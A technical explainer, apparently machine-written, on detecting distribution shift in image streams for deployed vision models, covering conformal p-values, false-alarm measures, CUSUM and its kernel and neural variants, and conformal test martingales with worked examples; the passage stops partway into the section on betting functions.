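# Detecting distribution shift in image streams with martingales and CUSUM: detection delay and false alarms

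## What does a monitor on an image stream watch, and how are its mistakes counted?

A vision model learns from images drawn from some probability distribution, which depends on the roads, patients or products its builders photographed. That distribution can change once the model is in use, which is called a distribution shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital replacing a scanner and a camera lens degrading. The model's accuracy may drop after a shift, and the drop can go unnoticed for a long time because the correct labels needed to detect errors usually arrive late or never. The images are available immediately, so a program called a shift monitor runs beside the model, checks them as they arrive, and raises an alarm when they stop looking like draws from the old distribution.

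Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, trace the statistics behind such monitors to the control charts that Walter Shewhart devised for factory production in the 1920s. Page's CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), introduced in 1954, adds up evidence of a change and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. Test martingales, a newer family of methods, measure the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the images have changed.

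### From image to alarm

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents a complete monitor for an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, at 20 frames a second, and a controller uses the estimate to brake. The network was trained on frames with little or no rain, and its average error in testing was 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier simulated rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the moving car hit the stopped one.

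The monitor takes the same frames and uses a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each one into a short code and rebuild it from that code. This network was trained on the light-rain frames too, so it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar frames badly. Each rebuilt copy gets a score, its squared difference from the original frame, which is larger when the frame is stranger. Scores that increase with strangeness are called "nonconformity scores". The monitor then ranks the score against those of a set of ordinary frames, feeds the ranks into a running statistic that grows while frames keep ranking as strange, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. Other monitors follow the same steps with different components. For example, the score can be the entropy of a classifier's output, which is high when the classifier is undecided, or a distance in the space of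 a network's internal features.

A monitor reduces each image to a score because tests that compare two samples lose power as the number of values per image grows, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured this loss on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), under a range of simulated shifts. Given 50 images from the new distribution, tests on raw pixels detected 26% of the shifts, while tests on the ten class probabilities of a trained classifier detected 47%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 54% and 70%. Principal component analysis, the standard linear way to shorten a list of values, detected 30% with 50 images and tied with raw pixels at 100, so the gain depends on keeping the features that the shift changes and not on compression alone.

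There is a second, more mundane reason. Ranking needs an order, and numbers have an obvious one while images do not.

Many different images share a score, so a monitor can miss some changes. If somebody remounts a camera so that every frame is mirrored, a monitor that tracks average brightness will not detect it, because mirroring doesn't change brightness. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very rare without an adversary. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that a score can at best preserve the separation between the old and new distributions. The score that preserves all of it is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable an image is after the change than before, but nobody knows that ratio for real photographs.

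### Ranking against ordinary images

The stock of ordinary images is called the reference set, or calibration set. These images come from the old distribution, but the scorer must not have trained on them. Cai and Koutsoukos trained on 8,160 light-rain frames and collected another 2,040 as the reference set. An autoencoder tends to rebuild its training images better than new ones, so if the reference set contained training images, an ordinary new frame would look strange by comparison.

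The rank of a new score among $n$ reference scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is its conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of reference scores at least as large as the new score}}{n}.$$

If the autoencoder rebuilds 51 of the 2,040 reference frames at least as badly as the new frame, then $p = 51/2040 = 0.025$. A small $p$ means the image is unusual. Some methods rank each image against all earlier images in the stream instead of a fixed set. After a change, the changed images then join the comparison group and make later ones like them look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping the reference set fixed.

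Ranks are only meaningful if the new and reference images are exchangeable as long as nothing has changed, meaning that reordering them does not alter their joint distribution. Photographs drawn at random from one archive meet this condition, but consecutive frames from a car approaching a bridge do not, because the bridge gets bigger from frame to frame. If the images are exchangeable, a new image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p-values of 0.01 or less occur about once in a hundred images. The advantage of ranks is that this rate holds whichever score the monitor uses and however that score is distributed.

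A single small p-value is weak evidence that the distribution has shifted. In one of the CARLA runs with acceptable weather, a speed-limit sign came into view, and the autoencoder could not reconstruct it accurately. The p-values fell and the running statistic rose, then both returned to normal once the car had passed the sign. The frames with the sign were unusual, but the stream still came from the distribution the network was trained on. An alarm over the sign would therefore be a mistake for a shift detector, though arguably not for an anomaly detector, which assesses single images.

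A stream can also shift without containing any odd images, and a monitor built to look for odd images is poorly suited to detecting this. Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all of the images of one class from the test stream. The remaining images were all ordinary and only the class proportions changed, so inspecting images one at a time could not have revealed the shift. Their best classifier-based test detected it in 7% of trials with 200 images, 33% with 500 and 70% with 10,000.

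### Delay, misses and false alarms

$T$ is the index of the last image before the change, so image $T+1$ is the first from the new distribution, and $\tau$ is the index of the image at which the monitor raises its alarm. If a lens fogs up between frames 1,000 and 1,001 and the alarm comes at frame 1,018, then $T = 1000$ and the detection delay is $\tau - T = 18$ frames, or 0.9 seconds at 20 frames a second. An alarm is false if it comes at or before $T$, or if the stream's distribution never changes.

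A missed change is harder to define, because a monitor that keeps running may still raise an alarm later. Many monitors will eventually raise one, if only by chance. Counting misses therefore requires a deadline, which in the braking experiment was the end of the run.

The two standard measures of false alarms are both defined for an endless stream with no change. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations before the alarm, $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. The probability of false alarm (PFA) is the chance that an alarm ever occurs, $\mathbb{P}(\tau < \infty)$. An operator sets a target of either an ARL of at least $\gamma$ or a PFA of at most $\alpha$.

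Nobody can have a finite ARL and a PFA below one together. Suppose that the PFA is 5%. Then 95% of all quiet streams run forever without an alarm, and for every number $n$, however large,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; n\,\mathbb{P}(\tau > n) \;\ge\; n\,(1 - \mathrm{PFA}) \;=\; 0.95\,n.$$

Since $n$ can be as large as one likes, the ARL is infinite. Read backwards, the same line shows that a monitor with a finite ARL has a PFA of exactly one: leave it running on unchanged images and a false alarm is certain to come eventually. (An infinite ARL does not guarantee a PFA below one. A walker who steps up or down on fair coin flips is certain to reach the next stair up at some point, yet the expected waiting time is infinite.)

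The right target depends on what happens after an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend PFA where a false alarm is unacceptable and ARL where an occasional one is tolerable. A hospital that takes a radiology model out of service after an alarm, until a committee has validated it again, will want a small chance of ever having a false alarm. If an alarm only makes a technician look at a few frames from a roadside camera, one false alarm a week is acceptable, and an ARL of one week expresses that directly. The PFA guarantee covers only the first alarm, so if the operator restarts the monitor after a false one, the new run carries its own chance $\alpha$ of another.

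The stricter guarantee, PFA control, slows detection. Liu and colleagues prove that under it, every method's detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift.

ARL is only an average, so a monitor with a long ARL can still have a high chance of an early false alarm. For example, a monitor could flip a coin at the start and raise a false alarm on the first frame if it lands heads, or after two days if it lands tails. Its ARL would be one day, but half of its operators would get a false alarm immediately. Respectable methods can have a milder form of this problem. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a detector for heart-attack patients with an ARL of about 180 measurements. The time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of one within the first 60 measurements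 is about 28%.

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, credits an earlier paper by Mei with warning that a large ARL can hide early false alarms. He studies a condition that rules out the coin-flip monitor by requiring that, for every $t$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ observations be at most $t/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is one day's worth of observations, this caps the chance of a false alarm in the first hour at 1 in 24. Some such condition also seems necessary in theory, because ARL control alone does not make delay a very good measure of detection. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs a case where evidence of the change cannot build up at any positive rate, yet alarm rules meet every ARL target with a worst-case delay of at most two observations. When a paper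 reports an ARL, it is worth checking whether the method also satisfies the early-alarm bound.

### Why not put a threshold on every frame?

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever a frame's p-value is 0.01 or below, which gives a false-positive rate of 1% per frame. At 20 frames a second, that is 720 false alarms in an hour of 72,000 frames.

Nguyen and Wang (2026) analyse this rule in *Statistical process control via p-values*. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, a cutoff of $\varepsilon$ gives an ARL of $1/\varepsilon$, here 100 frames or five seconds, and the chance of no alarm in $t$ frames is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. For one minute of video, that chance is about 6 in a million. Dependence between frames can shorten the ARL, though never below $(1 + 1/\varepsilon)/2$, here 50.5 frames, and it does not change the expected count of 720 alarms. Because neighbouring frames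 resemble each other, the alarms would tend to come in bursts.

A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms, but the size of the reference set limits how much. One false alarm a day means one in 1,728,000 frames. With 2,040 reference images, the most extreme possible result is a frame that scores higher than all of them. Under exchangeability, this happens on average for one in 2,041 ordinary frames, or about 35 times an hour. A rule based on the rank of a single frame cannot have a lower false alarm rate unless it never raises an alarm. Even with unlimited reference images, a moderate shift may produce hardly any frames extreme enough to cross a strict cutoff.

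Accumulating evidence over several frames avoids both problems, because a real shift keeps producing strange frames, while chance rarely produces several in a row. A monitor can keep the lenient cutoff of 0.01 but raise the alarm only after three strange frames in a row. If frames were independent, the expected time to a false alarm would rise from five seconds to about 14 hours. If half of all frames fell below the cutoff after a shift, the single-frame rule would need two frames on average to raise its alarm, and the three-in-a-row rule would need 14. The second rule therefore adds 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds, of delay and reduces false alarms ten-thousandfold.

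These figures would not hold for real camera frames, because a traffic sign that stays in view for 0.15 seconds fills three frames and triggers the rule. In the braking experiment, though, fewer false alarms still came with a longer delay. Cai and Koutsoukos tested a CUSUM-type sum on 108 runs with acceptable weather and 92 with too much rain. In one configuration, raising the threshold from 42 to 49 reduced the number of acceptable-weather runs with false alarms from two to zero and lengthened the average delay from 17.9 to 19.8 frames. Neither threshold missed a rainy run.

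The absence of false alarms in 108 quiet runs deserves some caution, because the runs may have been short. The only one with a reported length took seven seconds, and if the others were similar, all 108 add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. At the usual 95% confidence, zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.7% per run, which would be about 14 an hour at that run length. The same monitor can look very different depending on whether its mistakes are counted per run or per hour.

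How much waiting is unavoidable depends on how different the new images are. The usual measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), the average evidence per observation that post-change data give against the old distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}\!\left[\ln \frac{f_{\text{after}}(x)}{f_{\text{before}}(x)}\right],$$

where $f_{\text{before}}$ and $f_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities (or densities) of an observation $x$ under the two distributions. Suppose that the score only records whether a frame is dark, and that a failing lens raises the share of dark frames from 10% to 50%. A dark frame then contributes $\ln 5 = 1.61$ and a light one $\ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$, so the average is 0.51 per frame.

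Wang and Xie quote the classical result that, for independent observations and a large target $\gamma$, no detector with an ARL of at least $\gamma$ can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than $\ln \gamma / \mathrm{KL}$. For the failing lens and one false alarm a day, this limit is $14.4/0.51$, about 28 frames or 1.4 seconds. The limit grows with the logarithm of $\gamma$, so a target of one false alarm a week adds only about four frames.

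## How does CUSUM decide when to raise an alarm, and what does its threshold cost in delay?

Page's CUSUM has a detection delay close to the limit of $\ln\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$ frames when the designer knows how the scores are distributed both before and after the shift. Designers hardly ever know this for photographs, but the known case is still the place to start because the kernel and neural-network versions use its recursion and much of its theory.

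### One number, updated with every image

Each score $x_t$ contributes its log-likelihood ratio, the evidence that this one image gives for a shift:

$$z_t = \ln\frac{f_{\text{after}}(x_t)}{f_{\text{before}}(x_t)}.$$

If the shift came right after image $k$, the evidence for it at time $t$ is $z_{k+1}+\dots+z_t$. Nobody knows $k$, so CUSUM takes the largest of these sums over all possible values, including $k=t$, which stands for "no shift yet" and has an empty sum of zero:

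$$S_t = \max_{0\le k\le t}\ \sum_{i=k+1}^{t} z_i .$$

As written, this is a search through the whole past of the stream. Wang and Xie show why the monitor can skip it. When the next image arrives, every existing candidate $k$ gains the same amount $z_{t+1}$, so whichever was ahead stays ahead. The only new candidate is $k=t+1$, with a sum of zero. Therefore

$$S_{t+1}=\max\,(0,\;S_t+z_{t+1}),\qquad S_0=0,$$

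and the monitor raises an alarm once $S_t\ge h$. It stores a single number. The reset at zero also turns out to be no extra rule. It happens whenever "no shift yet" overtakes all the earlier candidates.

Take the failing lens again, which raises the share of dark frames from 10% to 50%. A dark frame adds 1.61 and a light one subtracts 0.59. Over ten frames the sum might go like this:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
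|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | light | dark | light | light | light | dark | dark | light | dark | dark |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 4.24 | 5.85 |

At frame 5 the sum would have been −0.15, so it resets to zero. With $h=5$, the alarm comes at frame 10. The last reset also gives an estimate of the change time, here $T=5$. A shift right after frame 1 would also explain the dark frame 2, but the three light frames that follow lower the sum for that change time, which is only 5.70.

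The reset matters most after a long quiet period. Ordinary frames lower the plain running total by 0.37 each on average, so after 1,000 of them it would stand near −368. A failing lens raises it by 0.51 a frame and would need about 720 frames, or 36 seconds, just to bring it back to zero. (Martingales without a reset have the same trouble.)

### The Shiryaev–Roberts version

CUSUM keeps only the best candidate for the change time. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds all of them up, on the likelihood-ratio scale instead of the logarithmic one:

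$$R_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ \prod_{i=k}^{t}\frac{f_{\text{after}}(x_i)}{f_{\text{before}}(x_i)},\qquad R_{t+1}=(1+R_t)\,\frac{f_{\text{after}}(x_{t+1})}{f_{\text{before}}(x_{t+1})}.$$

The "1 +" in the recursion accounts for the new candidate. According to Wang and Xie, the procedure came from a Bayesian treatment with a geometric prior on the change time, and $R_t$ is the limit as the mean of that prior goes to infinity.

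In the ten frames above, each dark frame has a factor of 5 and each light one a factor of 5/9, and $R$ ends at about 1,283. The most likely change time contributes $e^{5.85}=347$ of this. The rest comes from less likely change times, the largest being right after frame 1 (298) and right after frame 4 (193).

### What the threshold guarantees

The sum $R_t$ gives a short proof of CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee. On ordinary images the likelihood ratio averages 1 (for the lens, $0.1\times 5+0.9\times\tfrac59=1$), so the recursion makes $R$ grow by one per image on average while nothing changes. A monitor that raises an alarm when $R$ reaches a level $A$ therefore has an ARL of at least $A$ images.

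Whenever $S_t$ is positive, $e^{S_t}$ is one of the terms in $R_t$. CUSUM with threshold $h$ thus cannot raise an alarm before $R$ has reached $e^h$, and

$$\mathrm{ARL}\;\ge\;e^{h}.$$

An operator who wants an ARL of $\gamma$ can set $h=\ln\gamma$.

Wang and Xie prove the same bound in a different way. They cut the quiet stream into cycles, each ending when the sum falls back to zero or reaches $h$. Within a cycle, $e^{S}$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game, so the chance of reaching $e^h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. On average, then, at least $e^h$ cycles pass before a false alarm. The proof counts each cycle as a single image, which makes the bound loose because many cycles last longer.

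After the shift the sum rises by the KL divergence per image on average. It has to climb to $h$, so

$$\text{delay}\;\approx\;\frac{h}{\mathrm{KL}}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This is the central trade-off. The ARL grows exponentially with the threshold and the delay grows only in proportion to it.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose that ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the shift raises the mean by $\mu$ and leaves the spread alone. Then

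$$z_t=\mu x_t-\frac{\mu^2}{2},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

For a shift of half a standard deviation, KL is 0.125. An ARL of 10,000 frames, or 500 seconds at 20 frames a second, requires $h=9.21$ and gives a delay of about $9.21/0.125=74$ frames. Reducing false alarms to one a day (every 1.73 million frames) requires $h=14.36$ and gives a delay of about 115 frames. False alarms therefore become 173 times rarer for an extra 41 frames of delay, or about two seconds. The size of the shift affects the delay far more. Because KL is proportional to the square of $\mu$, a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

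How good is the approximation? It leaves out three things. The sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, which is called overshoot. The resets help the sum along after the shift as well as before it. And the ARL is larger than $e^h$. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, give a ceiling on the worst-case average delay that allows for overshoot:

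$$\frac{h}{\mathrm{KL}}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}\big[\max(z,0)^2\big]}{\mathrm{KL}^2}.$$

In the example with $h=9.21$ this comes to about 85 frames.

For actual values rather than bounds, there is a standard approximation for Gaussian scores due to David Siegmund. Let $d$ be the shift for which the designer built the monitor and $\mu$ the true one, and write $\Delta=\mu-d/2$ and $b=h/d+1.166$. The average time to an alarm, starting from zero, is then

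$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},$$

or $b^2$ when $\Delta=0$. Setting $\mu=0$ gives the ARL, and setting $\mu$ to the true shift gives the delay.

With $d=\mu=0.5$ and $h=9.21$, the formula gives a delay of 70 frames and an ARL of about 143,000, fourteen times the guaranteed 10,000. An operator who needs a true ARL of only 10,000 could lower the threshold to 6.55 and detect the shift in about 49 frames instead of 74. For one false alarm a day, the delay would be about 90 frames instead of 115.

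Those delays can be shorter than the limit of $\ln\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$ because the limit only holds in proportion, as $\gamma$ becomes very large. At these run lengths, a constant gap of 25 frames is still a sizeable fraction of the total. The formula predicts the difference between delays better than the delays themselves, since the delays for the two targets differ by 41 frames both in the formula and in the results.

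Individual delays also vary widely around the average. At $h=9.21$ the standard deviation is about 34 frames, and roughly one shift in 25 takes more than twice the average delay to detect. All of these results assume that frames are independent, which is a strong assumption for video.

### In what sense is CUSUM optimal?

A delay averaged over many streams could hide some very bad ones, so Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a monitor by its worst case. As Flynn and Yoo set it out, the criterion takes the expected delay given everything that happened before the shift, and then the worst value over all change times and all possible pre-change histories:

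$$\sup_{T}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\tau-T)^+\,\big|\,x_1,\dots,x_T\big].$$

The "ess sup" is a maximum that ignores histories of probability zero, and $(\cdot)^+$ counts negative delays as zero. For CUSUM, the worst histories are those that leave the sum at zero when the shift arrives. A running total without resets has no worst history, because the total can always be lower when the shift arrives, so the criterion is infinite.

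Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard, meaning that as the target ARL grows, the fraction by which any other procedure could be faster shrinks to zero. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the optimality is exact, so CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any procedure with at least the same ARL. Both theorems take the worst case over the change time and the observations before it.

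Wang and Xie use a milder criterion that Moshe Pollak introduced in 1985. It still takes the worst change time, but it averages the delay over the histories that have not yet raised an alarm. CUSUM has the same worst-case delay under both criteria, because its delay is longest when the sum starts at zero. A developer can therefore measure that delay by feeding the monitor shifted images from the first frame on. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is nearly optimal under Pollak's criterion and exactly optimal for a delay that averages over change times, so the choice between the two procedures depends on which kind of delay the operator cares about. The optimality theorems for both procedures assume that the monitor uses the correct distributions.

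### Guessing the size of the shift

In the Gaussian case, dividing the recursion by $d$ puts it in the form that factory control charts use:

$$C_{t+1}=\max\Big(0,\;C_t+x_{t+1}-\frac d2\Big).$$

The subtracted term $d/2$ is the allowance. It is half the shift that the monitor is meant to detect, and it makes the sum drift down on ordinary images and up after a large enough shift. (The threshold for $C$ is $h/d$.)

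The designer has to choose $d$ without knowing the true shift. A wrong choice affects the delay but not the false-alarm guarantee, because the likelihood ratio still averages 1 on ordinary images whatever $f_{\text{after}}$ is in its numerator. Every monitor in the next table uses $h=9.21$, which guarantees an ARL of 10,000. The delays are in frames and come from Siegmund's approximation.

| True shift (standard deviations) | Monitor built for 0.25 | Built for 0.5 | Built for 1 |
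|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 272 | 384 | 1,383 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 70 | 108 |
| 1 | 43 | 25 | 19 |

Setting $d$ too high can delay detection much more than setting it too low. When the true shift is less than half of $d$, the allowance outweighs it and the sum keeps drifting down even after the change, so an alarm needs a chance run of high scores. Setting $d$ too low adds at most 28 frames of delay in this table. It is therefore sensible to set $d$ to the smallest shift worth detecting. Wang and Xie suggest basing $f_{\text{after}}$ on either this smallest shift or a specific anomaly that the operator has in mind.

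An error in $f_{\text{before}}$ is more dangerous. An estimate of the average ordinary score from 100 independent reference images is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations. If ordinary scores average that much above the estimate, the ARL of the monitor with $d=0.5$ falls from about 143,000 frames to about 7,800, below the 10,000 that the threshold was supposed to guarantee. Wang and Xie treat $f_{\text{before}}$ as known because ordinary data are usually plentiful, but this calculation suggests that 100 independent images can be too few.

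The designer can also avoid guessing the shift by estimating it while the monitor runs. Adaptive CUSUM scores each new image using an $f_{\text{after}}$ fitted to the images just before it. Because the fit never uses the image being scored, the likelihood ratio still averages 1 on ordinary images and the bound $\mathrm{ARL}\ge e^h$ still holds. The generalized likelihood ratio procedure instead searches over shift sizes as well as change times. It loses the simple recursion, and its computation per image generally grows with the length of the stream unless the designer limits the search to recent images.

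### Replacing the likelihood ratio with a kernel

All these methods need formulas for the distributions, or at least a family of formulas. A team with a camera and an archive has samples and nothing else. Flynn and Yoo's KCUSUM (kernel CUSUM) works from samples. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two observations are, for example $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$, which equals 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 for very different ones. KCUSUM takes two new observations $x,x'$ and two reference observations $y,y'$ and computes

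$$g=k(x,x')+k(y,y')-k(x,y')-k(x',y).$$

Before a shift, all four terms have the same mean, so $g$ averages zero. After a shift, it averages the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the old and new distributions that, for the kernel above, is zero only if they are identical. A sum with zero drift would eventually cross any threshold, so KCUSUM subtracts an allowance $a$ from every $g$. The drift is $-a$ before the shift and $\mathrm{MMD}^2-a$ after it, so the method is designed for shifts with an MMD above $\sqrt a$.

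If the kernel never exceeds $K$, Flynn and Yoo prove that

$$\mathrm{ARL}\ge 2\exp\!\Big(\frac{h}{4K}\ln\big(1+\tfrac{a}{4K}\big)\Big),\qquad \text{delay}\le\frac{2h}{\mathrm{MMD}^2-a}+\frac{8K^2}{(\mathrm{MMD}^2-a)^2}.$$

The delay is again logarithmic in the ARL, but the constants are very large. With the paper's illustrative values ($K=0.5$, $a=1/32$, $\mathrm{MMD}^2=1/6$), guaranteeing an ARL of 10,000 requires $h\approx1{,}099$, and the upper bound on the delay is then about 16,300 observations. That is longer than the target ARL, so the bounds show how KCUSUM scales but give very little indication of how quickly it detects a change.

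In one simulated stream whose variance quadrupled, KCUSUM needed 26 observations to detect the change and exact CUSUM needed 13, though their thresholds were not matched for false alarms. The paper's larger simulations used vectors of four numbers. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (Saravanan, Siehien and colleagues, 2024) used data from molecular simulations.

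KCUSUM uses each observation in only one comparison, which wastes information. *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection* (Wei and Xie, 2022) compares whole blocks instead. Its monitor keeps the last $w$ observations. For every block length from 2 to $w$, it measures the MMD between the most recent block and several blocks of reference data, divides by the standard deviation expected without a shift, and keeps the largest result. Trying all block lengths serves the same purpose as CUSUM's maximum over change times, since the block with the largest result is likely to start just after the shift.

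Wei and Xie approximate the delay as $h/(\rho\,\mathrm{MMD}^2)$, where $\rho$ depends on how much the kernel comparisons vary on ordinary data. They show that a window of order $\ln\gamma$ performs nearly as well as unlimited memory.

The simplest approximation they derive for the ARL is $\sqrt{2\pi}\,h\,e^{h^2/2}/w$. With a correction for skewness, their approximations matched simulations reasonably well on Gaussian data but less well on exponential and Laplace data, where they suggest using them as a starting point for tuning. The simple formula cannot hold for very long run lengths, because the threshold, and with it the delay, would grow only like $\sqrt{\ln\gamma}$, and the delay would eventually fall below the minimum possible for any detector.

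### Learning the likelihood ratio with a network

*Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (2022) takes a different route and tries to learn the log-likelihood ratio itself. Its monitor, NN-CUSUM, trains a small neural network during deployment to tell recent observations from reference ones. Consider an input $x$ on which the network outputs $g$. The usual logistic loss charges it, on average,

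$$f_{\text{before}}(x)\ln(1+e^{g})+f_{\text{after}}(x)\ln(1+e^{-g}),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{g}=f_{\text{after}}(x)/f_{\text{before}}(x)$. A perfectly trained classifier would therefore output exactly the increment that CUSUM needs.

Real training falls short of that, and a network can also memorise its training data. NN-CUSUM therefore splits the recent window in two, trains the network on one part and computes the increment from the other. The increment is the network's average output on new observations, minus its average output on reference observations, minus an allowance. The designer has to supply a pool of reference data, the allowance, a window length and enough computing power to keep training the network.

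The paper's delay bound is the usual threshold divided by net drift, plus up to one window length when successive windows overlap. The proof covers a simplified loss related to the MMD. With the logistic loss, the delay could in theory match $h/\mathrm{KL}$, but according to the paper this is hard to achieve in training. The paper gives no formula for the ARL and sets thresholds by simulation. Because the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, fairly short runs without a shift are enough to estimate a long ARL.

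### What does it cost not to know the distributions?

Wei and Xie compared these monitors with exact CUSUM on simulated data, with thresholds set for an ARL of 1,000 and a shift after 100 observations. The data were vectors of 20 or 50 numbers, drawn from a standard Gaussian before the shift and a mixture of Gaussians after it. Each setting had 1,000 runs, and the table gives the average delay over the runs with a valid detection.

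| Monitor | Delay, 20 numbers | False alarms | Missed | Delay, 50 numbers | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact CUSUM | 13.3 | 160 | 0 | 2.0 | 98 | 0 |
| Online kernel CUSUM | 28.6 | 206 | 0 | 47.1 | 131 | 0 |
| NN-CUSUM | 150.8 | 103 | 0 | 328.6 | 24 | 2 |
| KCUSUM | 296.3 | 193 | 200 | 398.8 | 92 | 657 |

The best of the three sample-based monitors takes about twice as long as exact CUSUM to detect the shift with 20 numbers, and more than 20 times as long with 50. The extra numbers make the shift easier to detect when the likelihood ratio is known, but harder to detect by comparing samples.

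The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the methods had different false-alarm rates. If the time to a false alarm is exponential with a mean of 1,000, about 95 runs in 1,000 should raise one within the first 100 observations. In the 20-number setting, NN-CUSUM had 103 such runs, but online kernel CUSUM had 206, which would fit an ARL nearer 430. A threshold that was too low may explain some of the kernel method's lead, but hardly a fivefold lead, because delay depends on the logarithm of the ARL.

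Only Wei and Xie tested their method on images. They used streams of MNIST images that switch from one digit to another, with 3,000 earlier images for reference and a target ARL of 1,000. To make the task harder, they subtracted each digit's average image so that a monitor of average pixel values could not detect the switch. Their monitor detected the change faster than a kernel test with a fixed block length for 79 of the 90 ordered pairs of digits. Its average delay ranged from 2.6 images for a change from 5 to 8 up to 41 for a change from 7 to 2. Each test stream had only 100 images, so the averages could not include longer delays.

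Detection delay depended heavily on the direction of the change. Detecting a change from digit 0 to digit 2 took 3.4 images on average, while detecting the reverse took 29. The MMD with a given kernel is the same in both directions, so the difference must come from the pre-change digit, which sets both the kernel width and how much variation counts as normal. The delay in detecting the start of a condition, such as day turning to night, may therefore differ from the delay in detecting its end.

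The shift in the digits is also easy to detect, because every image after the change belongs to a new class. At 20 frames a second, an ARL of 1,000 images would mean a false alarm every 50 seconds on average, far more often than most operators would accept.

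## How can a martingale detect a shift when neither distribution is known?

CUSUM needs the score distributions before and after the shift, and its kernel and neural-network versions need samples and an allowance that the designer chooses. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) introduced a method that needs neither distribution. It ranks each new image among the images so far, and an imaginary gambler bets on the ranks. The gambler's wealth is the conformal test martingale. The bets are fair as long as the images are exchangeable, so a large gain is evidence of a shift.

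### From images to p-values

Suppose that $n$ images have arrived, with nonconformity scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$. The conformal p-value of the newest is

$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: a_i>a_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i\le n: a_i=a_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The counts include the newest image, which always ties with itself. If the fifth image has the second-highest score of the five, one score is higher and one (its own) is equal, so $p_5=(1+\theta_5)/5$, which lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the random number, $p_5$ could take only five values. It matters even more when scores often tie, as they do with the dark-or-light score of the failing lens.

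Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. They are uniform because the newest image is equally likely to take any of the $n$ places in the ranking, and $\theta_n$ spreads the p-value evenly within that place. Independence is less obvious, since all the ranks come from the same images, but an example with three images shows why it holds. If their scores differ, the images can arrive in six equally likely orders. The second image has two possible ranks on arrival and the third has three, and each of the six combinations comes from exactly one order. Knowing the second image's rank therefore doesn't help the gambler predict the third's. The same counting works for longer streams.

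The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on what the scores measure. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) requires only that reordering the images reorders their scores in the same way. A network that stays fixed during the stream satisfies this condition. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) points out that even a constant score is allowed. Every image then ties with every other, so $p_n$ equals $\theta_n$ and the gambler is betting on the monitor's own random numbers. The guarantee still holds, but the monitor can't detect any shift.

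The choice of score affects the delay, sometimes by a large factor. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, measured this on chemical data for wines that switched from white to red. With the same bets and alarm threshold, the median delay was 29 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training example, and 720 when it was the absolute error of one of the prediction models. Only the second score needed the wines' true quality ratings.

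Papers differ on which p-values indicate a strange observation. Vovk and colleagues use conformity scores, which are larger for more ordinary observations, and count the scores below the new one, so a small $p$ still means strange. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also count the scores below the new one, but don't specify whether a high score means ordinary or strange. If the score is reconstruction error, which is higher for strange images, their formula gives those images p-values near 1, and a gambler who bets on small p-values will lose money on them when they should win it.

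### Betting on the p-values

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each image arrives, the gambler chooses a betting function $f$, which is never negative and averages 1 over the interval:

$$\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp=1.$$

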